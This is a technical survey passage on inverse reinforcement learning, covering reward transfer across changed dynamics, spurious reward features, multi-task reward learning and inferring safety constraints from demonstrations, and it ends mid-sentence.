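In Fu and colleagues' benchmarks, restricting AIRL to a state-only reward lowered its score even without any transfer. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811.2 for the expert. On the four-legged Ant, the restriction reduced the score from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3. The usual rewards for these tasks include a penalty for effort, which probably explains part of the loss.

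Fu and colleagues also proved that any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend on the state alone, but they assumed that the true reward does too. If the true reward includes a penalty for an action, such as slamming a door, a reward that transfers to all dynamics must also include that penalty.

Rewards that depend on actions need some other assumption. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) ties the shaping term to empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes another option, which is to use a known reward for one action in each state as an anchor, much as Hao and colleagues do.

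### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested transfer on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour under new dynamics. The version whose reward could depend on actions did only slightly better than acting at random.

They then trained a point mass to reach a goal in a maze by going round a wall on the left. In the test maze, it had to go round on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards that could depend on actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which also uses a discriminator but keeps only the policy, scored −29.9 (higher is better) when its policy was moved to the new maze.

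The last test used a four-legged "ant" that runs forwards for training, then the same ant with its two front legs disabled and shrunk. The altered ant needed a new gait, so copying the old one was useless.

| Method | Mean score on the disabled ant (5 runs) |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Earlier adversarial method (GAN-GCL), state-only reward | −43.4 |
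| Policy copied with GAIL | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The reward evidently captured the direction of travel, but the ant reached only 41% of the score possible with the true reward.

AIRL's success depended partly on how its discriminator was trained. A learned reward often explains behaviour only near the current policy and loses the signal that guided earlier ones, so a new policy trained on it from scratch can fail. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

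Several later groups got poor transfer from AIRL. Zhang and colleagues blame soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm these groups used to train the policy because it reuses old experience and so needs less new data. SAC adds a bonus for randomness. If the expert maximised reward without this bonus, the learned reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. The term disappears if the expert acts with the same bonus, as AIRL's derivation assumes, so the problem they describe is a kind of misspecification.

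Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation and used soft actor-critic (SAC) only in the new environment. This combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in every test, which included the original tasks, more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly.

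Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. It implies that transfer should almost always be possible in large environments, but it relies on the faulty rank condition. It also models the transition table as mostly random numbers, whereas a real robot can only move to nearby positions.

### Features that happen to accompany success

A learned reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a bag for an art class, and the only art supply in the demonstrations is a paintbrush. The reward has one feature that counts paintbrushes in the bag and another that counts art supplies. These counts are equal in every demonstration, so the demonstrations determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 10, modelling clay could be worth anything from 0 to 10 points, or more if the paintbrush weight is negative.

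The same problem arises in neural networks, whose features nobody has listed. A network's reward may depend on the brush's shape, its colour or its place on the table. The network may also assign an arbitrary reward to an object unlike any in its training data, even if its reward is correct for every familiar object.

Combining demonstrations from several people can create more of these accidental associations. If most of the drivers in a dataset happen to live near the river, the learned reward function may reward driving along the river for its own sake. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) keeps each expert's demonstrations separate and looks for features that explain all of them. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) applied the same principle to imitation.

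In the simpler version of their method, a network produces features $\varphi$, whose totals along a path $\xi$ are $\varphi(\xi)$. For each expert $e$, the training adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{D}_e}[\varphi(\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}[\varphi(\xi)]\,\big\|^2.$$

The first average is over that expert's demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_e$, and the second is over the paths the learned reward predicts. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If one driver often passes the river and another never does, no single prediction can match both averages. The network can reduce the penalty by shrinking the river feature and relying on features the drivers share, such as getting closer to the destination.

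Ovinnikov and colleagues added a version of this penalty to AIRL and tested it on five simulated robots. They used ten demonstrations per robot and created variety by adding noise to the expert's actions. They then changed the robots' body masses and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The smoothness penalty in the table is a standard alternative that discourages abrupt changes in the learned reward.

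| True reward earned | AIRL alone | With smoothness penalty | With invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty improved on plain AIRL for every robot, but ordinary smoothing achieved almost the same results on Hopper and Half-Cheetah and most of the gain on Walker. All these policies were trained with SAC, including during reward learning, so SAC does not always prevent transfer.

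The paper sets the penalty's weight separately for each robot and describes this dependence as the method's main limitation. Choosing the weight well would be hard without knowing the true reward. The variety was also artificial, so these tests provide little evidence about experts with different habits.

The penalty works on the assumption that differences between experts are irrelevant to the task, so it would not remove an irrelevant habit that all the experts share. The opposite mistake may be worse for safety. If only some experts carry knives with the blade pointing down, the method could treat this precaution as a personal quirk and remove it from the reward.

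### Inferring the person's intent with a language model

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model's general knowledge to decide which features matter. Their method, whose name stands for Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time rewards, leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates new situations into ones that the reward already covers. It has four steps:

1. The robot learns a reward from demonstrations by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In the experiments this reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between two objects.
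2. The language model GPT-4o compares the demonstrations with default behaviour in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. It then describes the person's likely intent, for example "pack art supplies".
3. When new objects appear, GPT-4o matches each one to a training object that plays the same role under this intent, or labels it a distractor. The clay becomes a paintbrush, and a toothbrush becomes a distractor.
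4. The robot evaluates possible movements with the old reward, as if the training objects were in the new objects' places.

The experiments with GIFT used a simulated robot arm and more than 50 objects, with different objects for training and testing. In the four tasks, the arm had to keep liquids away from objects that water could damage, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack either art supplies or reading material, and store either valuables or electronics in a drawer.

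The experiments compared GIFT with matching by appearance, matching by the similarity of verbal descriptions, and GPT-4o without the inferred intent. Each method predicted which of two movements the person would prefer, using 250 pairs per scene. A known reward function generated these preferences. GIFT's success rate was 20% better than the next best method on the packing and storing tasks, and 7% better on the other two.

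The other methods made errors that would matter in a home. Comparing objects by either appearance or wording made a toothbrush or a broomstick seem similar to a paintbrush, and a paper ring seem similar to a diamond one. Using the test answers to choose the similarity threshold reduced some of these errors but increased others. Without the intent, GPT-4o too often dismissed relevant objects as distractors.

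In a smaller test with demonstrations from a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay and storing a phone.

When the demonstrations fit more than one description, GIFT can still pick the wrong one. For example, a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but clay fits only the first. A better language model might pick the right description more often, but the demonstrations would still be ambiguous.

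Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT can't yet abstain when uncertainty is high. If it wrongly labelled a hearing aid as a distractor, the robot might carry coffee over it.

They also prove that the translation changes the learned reward only slightly if the matched objects are similar enough. They measure similarity according to the inferred intent, though, so the proof guarantees nothing if that intent is wrong. Their experiments used written descriptions of the objects and did not test whether a robot would recognise them reliably.

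### Which failures more data can fix

More demonstrations of the same kind reduce random errors in a learned reward, but they don't separate the effects of features that always occur together. A thousand more demonstrations with paintbrushes would still leave the value of clay unknown. A demonstration with clay would reveal it, but nobody can demonstrate every object a robot might meet, so the robot needs an assumption about which new objects are equivalent to familiar ones.

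However, new objects don't remove potential shaping if the dynamics stay the same. Removing it takes either a second expert with sufficiently different dynamics, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee, or an assumption such as a state-only reward or an anchor. Hao and colleagues note that under such an assumption, transfer becomes a standard statistical problem. More data can then reduce the remaining error, but if the assumption is false, more data only narrows the estimate around a wrong reward.

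Data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. In the door example, a state-only learner slams the door half the time, so the discriminator can still distinguish the learner from the expert after long training. In the two-action example, the mistake is detectable only with data from a second environment, because no state-only reward can fit the expert's behaviour both before and after the swap.

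## Can demonstrations of different tasks be pooled?

Observing an expert in a second environment is often impractical, but one environment may contain many people who want different things. On a train network, for example, some commuters care about speed and others about crowding. Each person's reward defines a separate task. A learner that fits every task separately needs many demonstrations of each, and one person's demonstrations tend to cover only the few states that suit that person.

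Pooling helps if the tasks have something in common. If the rewards are similar, the learner can estimate what a typical reward looks like (a prior) and needs less evidence about each new one. If the rewards depend on the same features, the learner has to discover those features only once. One person's choices can also indicate what a second person would do in states the second person never visits.

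However, pooling does not remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, because all the demonstrators face the same dynamics, so the learner still needs an anchor or a similar assumption.

### Learning what rewards are typical

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) treats each task's reward as a random draw from one unknown distribution. The method starts with a prior over that distribution and updates it on all the demonstrations, so evidence about one task's reward changes the estimates for the others. On small random problems with one 50-step demonstration per task, its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while a version that assumed one common reward slowly got worse.

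Other early methods sorted the demonstrations into clusters and fitted one reward to each. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that many such methods work only with discrete states and a limited set of features. They also don't use the demonstrations in one cluster to help learn the reward for another.

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered the Bayesian calculation intractable even for moderately sized problems. They kept the idea of a prior but reduced it to one extra term in the maximum entropy method. For each task $i$, the learner chooses reward weights $\theta_i$ to minimise

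$$-\sum_j\log P(\tau_i^{(j)}\,|\,\theta_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta_i-\bar\theta\|^2,$$

where $\tau_i^{(j)}$ are the demonstrations and $\bar\theta$ is the average of the weights over all tasks. The penalty pulls each task towards the average, and a task with many demonstrations can resist the pull.

The experiment used a 9-by-9 grid and three reward functions that gave the same values to dirt, grass and lava. One rewarded silver, one rewarded gold and one rewarded both. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations of each of two tasks and at most 100 of the third, which was treated as the new task. Two demonstrations of the new task were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and one was enough in the best run. The single-task method needed at least 50 in its best run, and several runs still had negative returns after 100. According to the paper's abstract, single-task methods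 need hundreds.

Treating all the demonstrations as if they came from one expert worked only for the task that valued both metals. With no demonstrations of the new task, every method failed on the silver-only and gold-only tasks. The prior reduced the amount of evidence the learner needed about a particular person, but the learner still needed some.

### Meta-learning

Pulling weights towards an average makes less sense for a neural network, because the size of a change in its weights can be a poor guide to how much the reward changes. Researchers therefore turned to meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

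Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for starting weights $\theta$ from which a few training steps produce a good reward:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{i}L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big).$$

Here $L_i$ measures how badly a reward explains the demonstrations of task $i$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The training step uses some of the demonstrations, and the others test the result. The method requires known dynamics. In simulated houses, an agent had to find objects or carry them to another room. After meta-training on 1,004 tasks, five demonstrations of a new task gave a reward whose optimal policy succeeded 77.3% of the time, against 65.4% for rewards learned from scratch. Ordinary pre-training, which learns a single reward that suits all the training tasks on average, did worse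 than learning from scratch, at 60.8%.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement and the need to label each demonstration with its task. One network converts a demonstration into a code $m$ for the task, and the reward $f(s,a,m)$ takes this code as an input. Training strengthens the statistical link between the code and the resulting behaviour, because otherwise the reward network could ignore the code.

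They repeated Fu and colleagues' test with the disabled ant, but now a single demonstration showed whether the ant had to walk forwards or backwards. Training on the inferred reward scored 152.6, compared with 331.2 for the expert and −27.9 for the best copied policy. AIRL without the code learned an average of the two tasks' rewards and scored −76.2. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied a similar design to industrial process control.

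Using varied tasks can also make it possible to separate what the tasks share from what is particular to each. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, assume a known reward for each task plus an unknown "common-sense" reward shared by all, much as in repeated inverse reinforcement learning. In one test, the shared part rewarded a simulated robot arm for moving at a certain speed. Learning from a single task produced an arm that moved correctly, but a new arm trained from scratch on the learned reward did not, even on the same task. Rewards learned from several versions of one task brought new arms to 82–93% of the target speed on that task, but only 20–50% on others. The reward learned from a wide variety of tasks transferred. If the shared part is a strict limit, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse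 reinforcement learning* (2026), the problem becomes learning a shared constraint.

### Filling in states that a person never visits

Suppose Ann starts in the kitchen and Ben in the study, and both walk to the hall, where the run ends. In each room, they either stop to tidy or walk on. Walking on has a reward of zero, and tidying does not affect which room comes next, so at temperature 1 the reward for tidying is the log odds that the person tidies. Ann tidies the kitchen 88% of the time and the hall 73%, which gives rewards of 2 for the kitchen and 1 for the hall. Ben tidies the hall 88% of the time and the study 27%, which gives 2 for the hall and −1 for the study.

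| Reward for tidying | Kitchen | Hall | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | not observed |
| Ben | not observed | 2 | −1 |

Each person covers one half of the house, and both halves include the hall. Ann's demonstrations alone give no information about the study, and Ben's give none about the kitchen. But suppose they have the same tastes and differ only in how strongly they feel. Ben's number for the hall is twice Ann's, so all his numbers are twice hers. Ann's missing number, for the study, is therefore −0.5, and Ben's, for the kitchen, is 4. If a new layout takes Ann through the study, the learner can predict that she will tidy it 38% of the time.

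Without the hall, any ratio between their numbers would fit, including a negative one. The same would be true if the shared room were one that both tidied exactly half the time, because both numbers would be zero.

### The low-rank method

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to many agents and several kinds of taste. Their table $\Theta$ has a row for each task and a column for each pair of state and action. Each entry compares the probability of an action with that of a fixed reference action $a_0$:

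$$\Theta_{i,(s,a)}=\log\frac{\pi_i(a|s)}{\pi_i(a_0|s)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

The second equality is the low-rank assumption. All the tasks share $k$ patterns of behaviour $\phi_j$, and task $i$ combines them with its own weights $W_{ij}$. The house example has one pattern, with weight 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben. The learner fits the patterns and weights jointly to everybody's choices, penalizing large values. It needs neither a simulator of the source environment nor a list of reward features.

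An agent can skip a state if the agents who do visit it reveal every pattern there. If commuters differ in how much they value speed and comfort, a station used only by people who care about speed reveals little about how comfort-lovers would behave there, however many people pass through. Each agent must also visit enough states to reveal its own weights. Tran and colleagues measure coverage by

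$$c_0=\inf_{\Delta\neq0}\frac{\sum_{i,s}d_{i,s}\,\|\Delta_{i,(s,\cdot)}\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2},$$

where $d_{i,s}$ is the probability that an observation comes from task $i$ in state $s$. The errors $\Delta$ range over a set that contains, with high probability, any error the estimator makes. If $c_0$ is zero, some of the errors in this set leave no trace in the data. In an example with two tasks and two states, one of the four combinations is never observed, yet $c_0$ is at least 1/76.

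In the house example, where $c_0$ is zero, this condition is stricter than the algebra requires. The theorem covers an estimator that penalises the overall size of the table (its nuclear norm) instead of fixing the number of patterns. Even with unlimited data and a vanishing penalty, that estimator would set Ben's number for the kitchen to about 1.1 instead of 4. The paper's actual algorithm fixes the number of patterns, so with one pattern and a negligible penalty it would find 4.

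### Why the cost grows with the number of patterns

In most environments, choices also reflect what happens later, so the learner has to convert the table into rewards. Tran and colleagues start from Cao and colleagues' formula and assume that a known weighted average of the rewards in each state equals a known number $g(s)$, which is the same for all tasks. This plays the part of an anchor. The reward is then

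$$r_i=L(\log\pi_i-g)+g,$$

where $L$ is a linear operation that depends on the weights in the average, the source dynamics and the discount factor. Applying $L$ is expensive because it involves looking ahead through all future steps. Since it is linear, the learner can apply it once to each pattern and combine the results using the weights $W_{ij}$. With $g=0$, a thousand tasks built from four patterns take four such calculations instead of a thousand.

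The shortcut is an approximation because it leaves out the term that makes each agent's action probabilities sum to 1, which generally does not have the low-rank form. In 12 comparisons, the shortcut did better in five, the exact calculation did better in five, and two showed no clear difference. Predicting behaviour in a new environment still takes a planning run for each agent, so the saving applies only to recovering the rewards.

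### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee covers the exact calculation in finite environments with known dynamics. For large samples and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the whole table is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{c_0}\sqrt{\frac{k\,\nu\,\log\big(2(N+|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)/\delta\big)}{n}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $n$ is the total number of observed choices, and $\nu$, which is at most 1, measures how concentrated the data are on one task or state. The suboptimality of each agent's predicted policy in the new environment is at most this error times a factor that depends on the new discount factor and on how strongly the new policies' occupancies amplify errors in the table. The bound therefore still applies if an agent moves into states it never visited before, provided $c_0$ is positive.

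The formula for the bound omits a constant factor, which is about 24 million with five actions and table entries between −3 and 3. In simulations, the error changed with the amount of data and the number of states as predicted, but it grew more slowly than predicted with the number of actions and patterns.

### Experiments with up to 128 agents

Tran and colleagues used a four-room grid containing objects to collect, a motorway simulator, and a recommender system whose simulated users tire of topics. Each agent's reward combined four features hidden from the learner. The table covers 128 agents with 500 decisions each. It shows the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that the agent had not visited but other agents had.

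| | Motorway | Four rooms | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank method | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Separate fit for each agent | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four clusters of agents | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

With only 100 decisions per agent, the low-rank method still reached correlations of 0.84, 0.40 and 0.74, while separate fitting fell to −0.10 on the motorway. In smaller groups, fitting one reward to all agents gave correlations of at most 0.15, even with 10,000 decisions per agent.

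To test whether coverage caused the improvement, they deleted observations in selected states from the agents who contributed most to one direction of the shared structure. Errors in that direction grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting it.

Only the recommender experiment tested policies under changed dynamics, by making each user's favourite topic appear less often. Without this change, behaviour cloning did about as well as the low-rank method. But for every 10 percentage points more time that policies spent in states the user had never visited, two methods that fit each agent separately lost about 17 percentage points of the best possible return. The low-rank method showed no clear change (a gain of 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 8.3).

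Computing time grew roughly as $N^{0.21}$, so going from 8 to 128 agents less than doubled it. At 128 agents, the method was between 4 and 13 times as fast as separate fitting with the same reward calculation. All the data were synthetic. Tran and colleagues also adjusted the true rewards to satisfy the assumption about averages before computing the correlations, so the correlations do not show what happens when that assumption is false.

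### When the rewards share no structure

Gleave and Habryka point out that if the rewards are unrelated, no method does better than fitting each task separately. The low-rank theory leads to the same conclusion. When the table's rank equals the number of tasks, the low-rank assumption excludes no errors, so $c_0$ is the smallest $d_{i,s}$, which is zero if any agent misses even one state. The learner also needs as many patterns as tasks, so it saves no computation.

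Assuming too much structure can make results worse, as when Xu and colleagues pre-trained on the average task. In Tran and colleagues' tests, using too few patterns reduced accuracy gradually, while using too many did little harm. They see an advantage in making an assumption about choices, which can be tested against data, instead of about hidden rewards. But it can be tested only where the agents were observed.

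Suppose Ann is allergic to the dust in the study and would never stop there. Her choices in the kitchen and hall don't show this, and neither do Ben's choices anywhere. Until the learner saw her in the study, it would still predict that she tidies it 38% of the time.

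## Is it better to learn a constraint than a reward?

A person with a dust allergy, like Ann in the last example, has a limit that no reward for tidying would change. A learner can represent such a limit as a penalty inside a reward function or as a separate constraint, and the two can look the same in a single task.

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while action B has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The average cost may not exceed 0.5, so the best safe policy takes A half the time.

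Suppose a learner watches this agent without knowing about the limit and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. An optimal policy can mix two actions only if they are equally good, so every reward that explains the mixture gives A and B the same value. Under any such reward, taking A every time is also optimal, even though doing so reaches twice the limit.

If the learner is given A's reward of 1, it can infer a penalty of 1 for A, which makes A and B equal in value. This penalty explains the behaviour in this task, but if A's reward later rises to 3, its value after the penalty is 2, and an agent using the penalty takes A every time. An agent that uses the cost and the limit still takes A half the time.

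### Two impossibility results and a reply

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove a general version of each problem. Their first proposition is that in some constrained decision problems, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has an optimal policy that breaks the constraints. This is because an unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy without randomness, while a constrained one may need randomness, as the A/B example does. The proposition doesn't imply that the learner will pick the unsafe policy, since in that example taking B every time is also optimal.

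A learner that acts with noise avoids the first problem in the example, because it takes equally good actions equally often, but it does not avoid the second. At temperature 1 and with a penalty of 1, it takes A 88% of the time once the reward for A is 3.

According to Lindner and colleagues' second proposition, there may be no single penalty function that makes the experts' behaviour optimal in two tasks, even when the tasks share their constraints and have known rewards. In the example, the penalty on A must be exactly 1 to explain the expert's behaviour in the first task and exactly 3 in the second.

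Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) reply in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that this result does not apply to their method, because they scale the learned cost differently for each task. They use a standard technique for constrained problems, which maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, where the weight $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. The learner raises $\lambda$ when the current policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit, until the policy meets the limit.

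When the reward for A is 3, the agent always takes A if $\lambda$ is below 3, so $\lambda$ rises, and always takes B if $\lambda$ is above 3, so $\lambda$ falls. The weight therefore hovers around 3 while the policy alternates between A and B. Kim and colleagues' algorithm returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, which here takes A about half the time. This mixing step therefore also deals with the first proposition.

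The right weight for a penalty depends on how much extra reward the agent could gain from the forbidden behaviour, which varies from task to task. If the limit is zero and rewards are bounded, one very large penalty could replace the constraint in every task. But the learner cannot determine how large that penalty must be from demonstrations, which show only that the penalty was large enough for the task observed.

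### Inferring a constraint from a known reward

Most methods for learning constraints assume that the learner already knows the task's reward and is missing only the constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) justifies this on the grounds that people usually want an agent to do one thing without doing various others, and the thing they want done is often easy to specify. In its example, an agent can reach the goal by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. The expert takes the upper bridge despite earning less reward, which suggests that something is wrong with the lower one, even if the learner never finds out what.

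Kim and colleagues state the general principle that if a reward-maximising policy takes an action and the expert does not, that action is likely to be forbidden. This inference can fail when the stated reward is incomplete. For example, if the expert avoids the lower bridge because the view is better from the upper one, and the reward omits the view, the learner will mistake a mild preference for a prohibition.

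Scobee and Sastry turned this principle into an algorithm in 2020. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, the method uses the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, in which a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. A constraint set $C$ is a list of forbidden state-action pairs, and any path that contains one of them has probability zero. If none of the $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$ breaks the constraints, their likelihood is

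$$P(\mathcal{D}\,|\,C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau\text{ avoids }C}e^{\beta r(\tau)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks better paths. The numerator does not depend on $C$, so a constraint improves the likelihood only by removing paths that the expert could have taken and did not, which shrinks $Z(C)$. Removing a high-reward path shrinks it most. The algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds, as a constraint, the state-action pair that raises the likelihood most.

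Suppose there are three routes worth 2, 1 and 0 points, $\beta$ is 1, and the expert always takes the 1-point route. With no constraints, the model gives that choice a probability of 24%. Forbidding the 2-point route raises the probability to 73%, and forbidding the 0-point route as well raises it to 100%. The greedy method therefore correctly forbids the 2-point route first.

The method needs a finite list of states and actions and a known transition law, and its formula is exact only when actions have certain outcomes. Anwar and colleagues removed the first two requirements with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ that outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "allowed". Training alternates between two steps:

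1. The agent learns a policy that earns as much of the known reward as possible while keeping its accumulated cost, $1-\zeta$, below a very small limit. The limit cannot be exactly zero because the network never outputs exactly 1.
2. The network raises $\zeta$ along the expert's paths and lowers it along the agent's paths. An extra term rewards outputs close to 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

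If the agent still earns more than the expert by doing something the expert avoids, the second step raises the penalty on that behaviour, and the agent has to look for another way to earn reward. Learning a new policy takes a long time, so the method reuses old paths for several network updates. It reweights each step by how much $\zeta$ has changed there and stops these updates when the old and new policies differ too much.

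In one test, an agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and earned 3 points for each tile marked with a dollar sign. An agent that only maximized reward stepped back and forth on a single tile, while one that also followed constraints learned from the expert drove around the track. In two other tests, simulated robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, but the expert never went more than 3 units behind the starting line. Agents with learned constraints matched the expert's reward and safety in all three environments.

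A simpler baseline, which added a learned penalty to the known reward and used no separate constraint, also worked in the training environment. The two methods' results differed only when Anwar and colleagues reused what each had learned on other robots, where the baseline failed. Tests in the training environment alone therefore give little reason to prefer a constraint.

### Why one task makes the learner too cautious

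In the three-route example, the greedy method could also forbid the worthless third route, which may be safe. With ten demonstrations, forbidding the best route makes the data about 57,000 times as likely, and then forbidding the third route makes the data another 23 times as likely. More demonstrations of the same task strengthen both conclusions.

The second conclusion would be sound if the expert were as noisy as the model assumes. Such an expert would take the worst route 27% of the time if it were allowed, so its absence from ten demonstrations would be evidence that it is forbidden. But a careful expert avoids a bad route because it is bad. If $\beta$ is 5 instead of 1, forbidding the worst route improves the likelihood by less than 1% per demonstration. Overestimating the expert's noise therefore produces false prohibitions.

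Kim and colleagues describe the same problem in neural methods. These usually train policies with a bonus for randomness, so the learner has some chance of visiting every state it can reach. The cost function has to separate the learner's behaviour from the expert's, which it can do most easily by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. If the expert only carried plates to the kitchen, the learned constraint might put the balcony off limits, and the robot would then not water the plants there.

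Their single-task method is a game with three levels:

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J(\pi_E,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,r-\lambda c)\big].$$

Here $J(\pi,f)$ is the average total of $f$ that policy $\pi$ collects. The inner two levels solve a constrained problem, and the outer level searches for the cost function $c$ under which the learner does worst compared with the expert. The limit is the expert's own cost under $c$, so the units of cost don't matter. If the learner doubles the cost of A in the opening example, the limit doubles too.

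Kim and colleagues prove that one of the cost functions found this way yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is nearly as safe under the true constraint. The remaining gap shrinks to zero as the search over cost functions continues. The expert does not have to be optimal, but the theorem covers only the task the expert demonstrated. A constraint that forbids everything except the expert's own behaviour meets the theorem's guarantee perfectly, because the resulting policy copies the expert.

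Demonstrations of other tasks can show that some places left unvisited in one task are harmless, so Kim and colleagues extend their game to several tasks. Lindner and colleagues accept a cautious constraint, which allows only mixtures of behaviours that experts have demonstrated.

### Can a learned penalty replace the constraint?

The three nested levels make these methods hard to train, since an error at one level disturbs the other two. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that one level is redundant during training. The policy responds only to the product $\lambda c$. If the learner may multiply any candidate cost function by any non-negative number and still have a valid candidate, it can learn the product directly:

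$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J(\pi_E,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,r-\lambda c)\big]\;=\;\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J(\pi_E,r-c)-J(\pi,r-c)\big].$$

The left side is at least as large as the right because $\lambda=1$ is one of the options, and the right side is at least as large as the left because every $\lambda c$ is itself a candidate. The remaining problem is inverse reinforcement learning in which the learner already knows part of the reward. Anwar and colleagues' network does not meet the condition, because its outputs cannot exceed 1.

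Hugessen and colleagues then made three practical changes. They used a cost network without an upper bound and trained it to output values near zero on the expert's data. They estimated future reward and future cost with separate networks, so that changes in the learned cost would not disturb the estimates of the fixed reward. They also periodically reset the last layer of the network that estimates future cost. The first change gave most of the improvement.

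They tested the method on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on how far the robot could go in one direction. They measured how often a run broke the constraint and how much reward the robot earned before the first violation. On average, the unmodified version did better than an established three-level method based on Anwar and colleagues' approach. With all three changes, the method earned more reward by a statistically significant margin on all four summary measures, and reduced violations by a significant margin on three. On one robot, they also mixed in demonstrations that broke the constraint, up to 80% of the data. Both methods kept violations near zero, and the simplified one earned more reward, although the difference was clear only when 20% of the data were unsafe.

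These comparisons do not isolate the effect of removing a level, because the simplified method trained its policies with soft actor-critic and the established one with proximal policy optimisation. Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild the established method with soft actor-critic but got poor results. They conclude that the simpler approach can be competitive, but do not claim that it is always better. Results also varied widely between runs.

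All of these tests took place in the training environment. Hugessen and colleagues argue, but did not test, that learning a reward instead of a constraint does not hurt transfer, because a designer can take the learned function out of the reward and use it as a constraint in the next task, with a new multiplier.

### What a fixed correction costs in a new environment

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that the simplified method learns faster but argue that what it learns can be unsafe when transferred. They compare two learners that both know the reward $r$. One learns a reward correction $\Delta r$ that makes the expert's policy optimal for $r+\Delta r$, and adds the same correction to the new reward after transfer. The other learns a cost function and uses it as a constraint.

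The two learners ask different things of the data. A correction is acceptable if no alternative to the expert's actions looks better under the corrected reward. A cost function must meet three conditions in every state:

- All actions that the expert takes have equal expected cost.
- An action that the expert avoids, although it would earn more reward, has a higher expected cost than the expert's actions.
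- An action that the expert avoids and that would earn no more reward does not have a higher expected cost.

The last two conditions make the principle behind constraint inference exact, but they also oblige the learner to estimate which actions would have earned more. This takes data. Suppose the learner can try any action in any state and ask what the expert would do there. To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, the following numbers of samples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors:

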